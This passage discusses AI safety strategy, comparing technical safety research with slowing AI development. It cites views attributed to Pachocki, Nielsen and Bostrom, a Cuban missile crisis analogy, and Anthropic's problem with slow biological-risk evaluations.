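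A laboratory can start technical research without anyone else's agreement, and can often test its methods on current models. But this research can also accelerate AI development. Companies hope that more powerful models will work out how to make later ones safe, which gives them a safety argument for building more powerful models. Nolan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has expressed that hope but also favours voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

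Slowing development acts on incentives most directly, but it needs the widest agreement. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because an imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as house locks are even though they don't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition probably stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology, mostly by making them too expensive to develop rather than through an outright ban. Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. Bostrom judged in 2014 that a decade's delay would add very little of that risk and might allow much better preparation.

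Delay would also improve judgment. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert F. Kennedy, who was in the group that decided the American response to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy believed that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a different course "filled with far more risks". If events had moved ten times faster, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

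AI companies already face a milder version of this problem. Anthropic found that studies of biological risk take so long that, by the time they finish, more powerful models are available. An enforced six-month gap between models might let some of those studies finish while their results still apply to the newest model.
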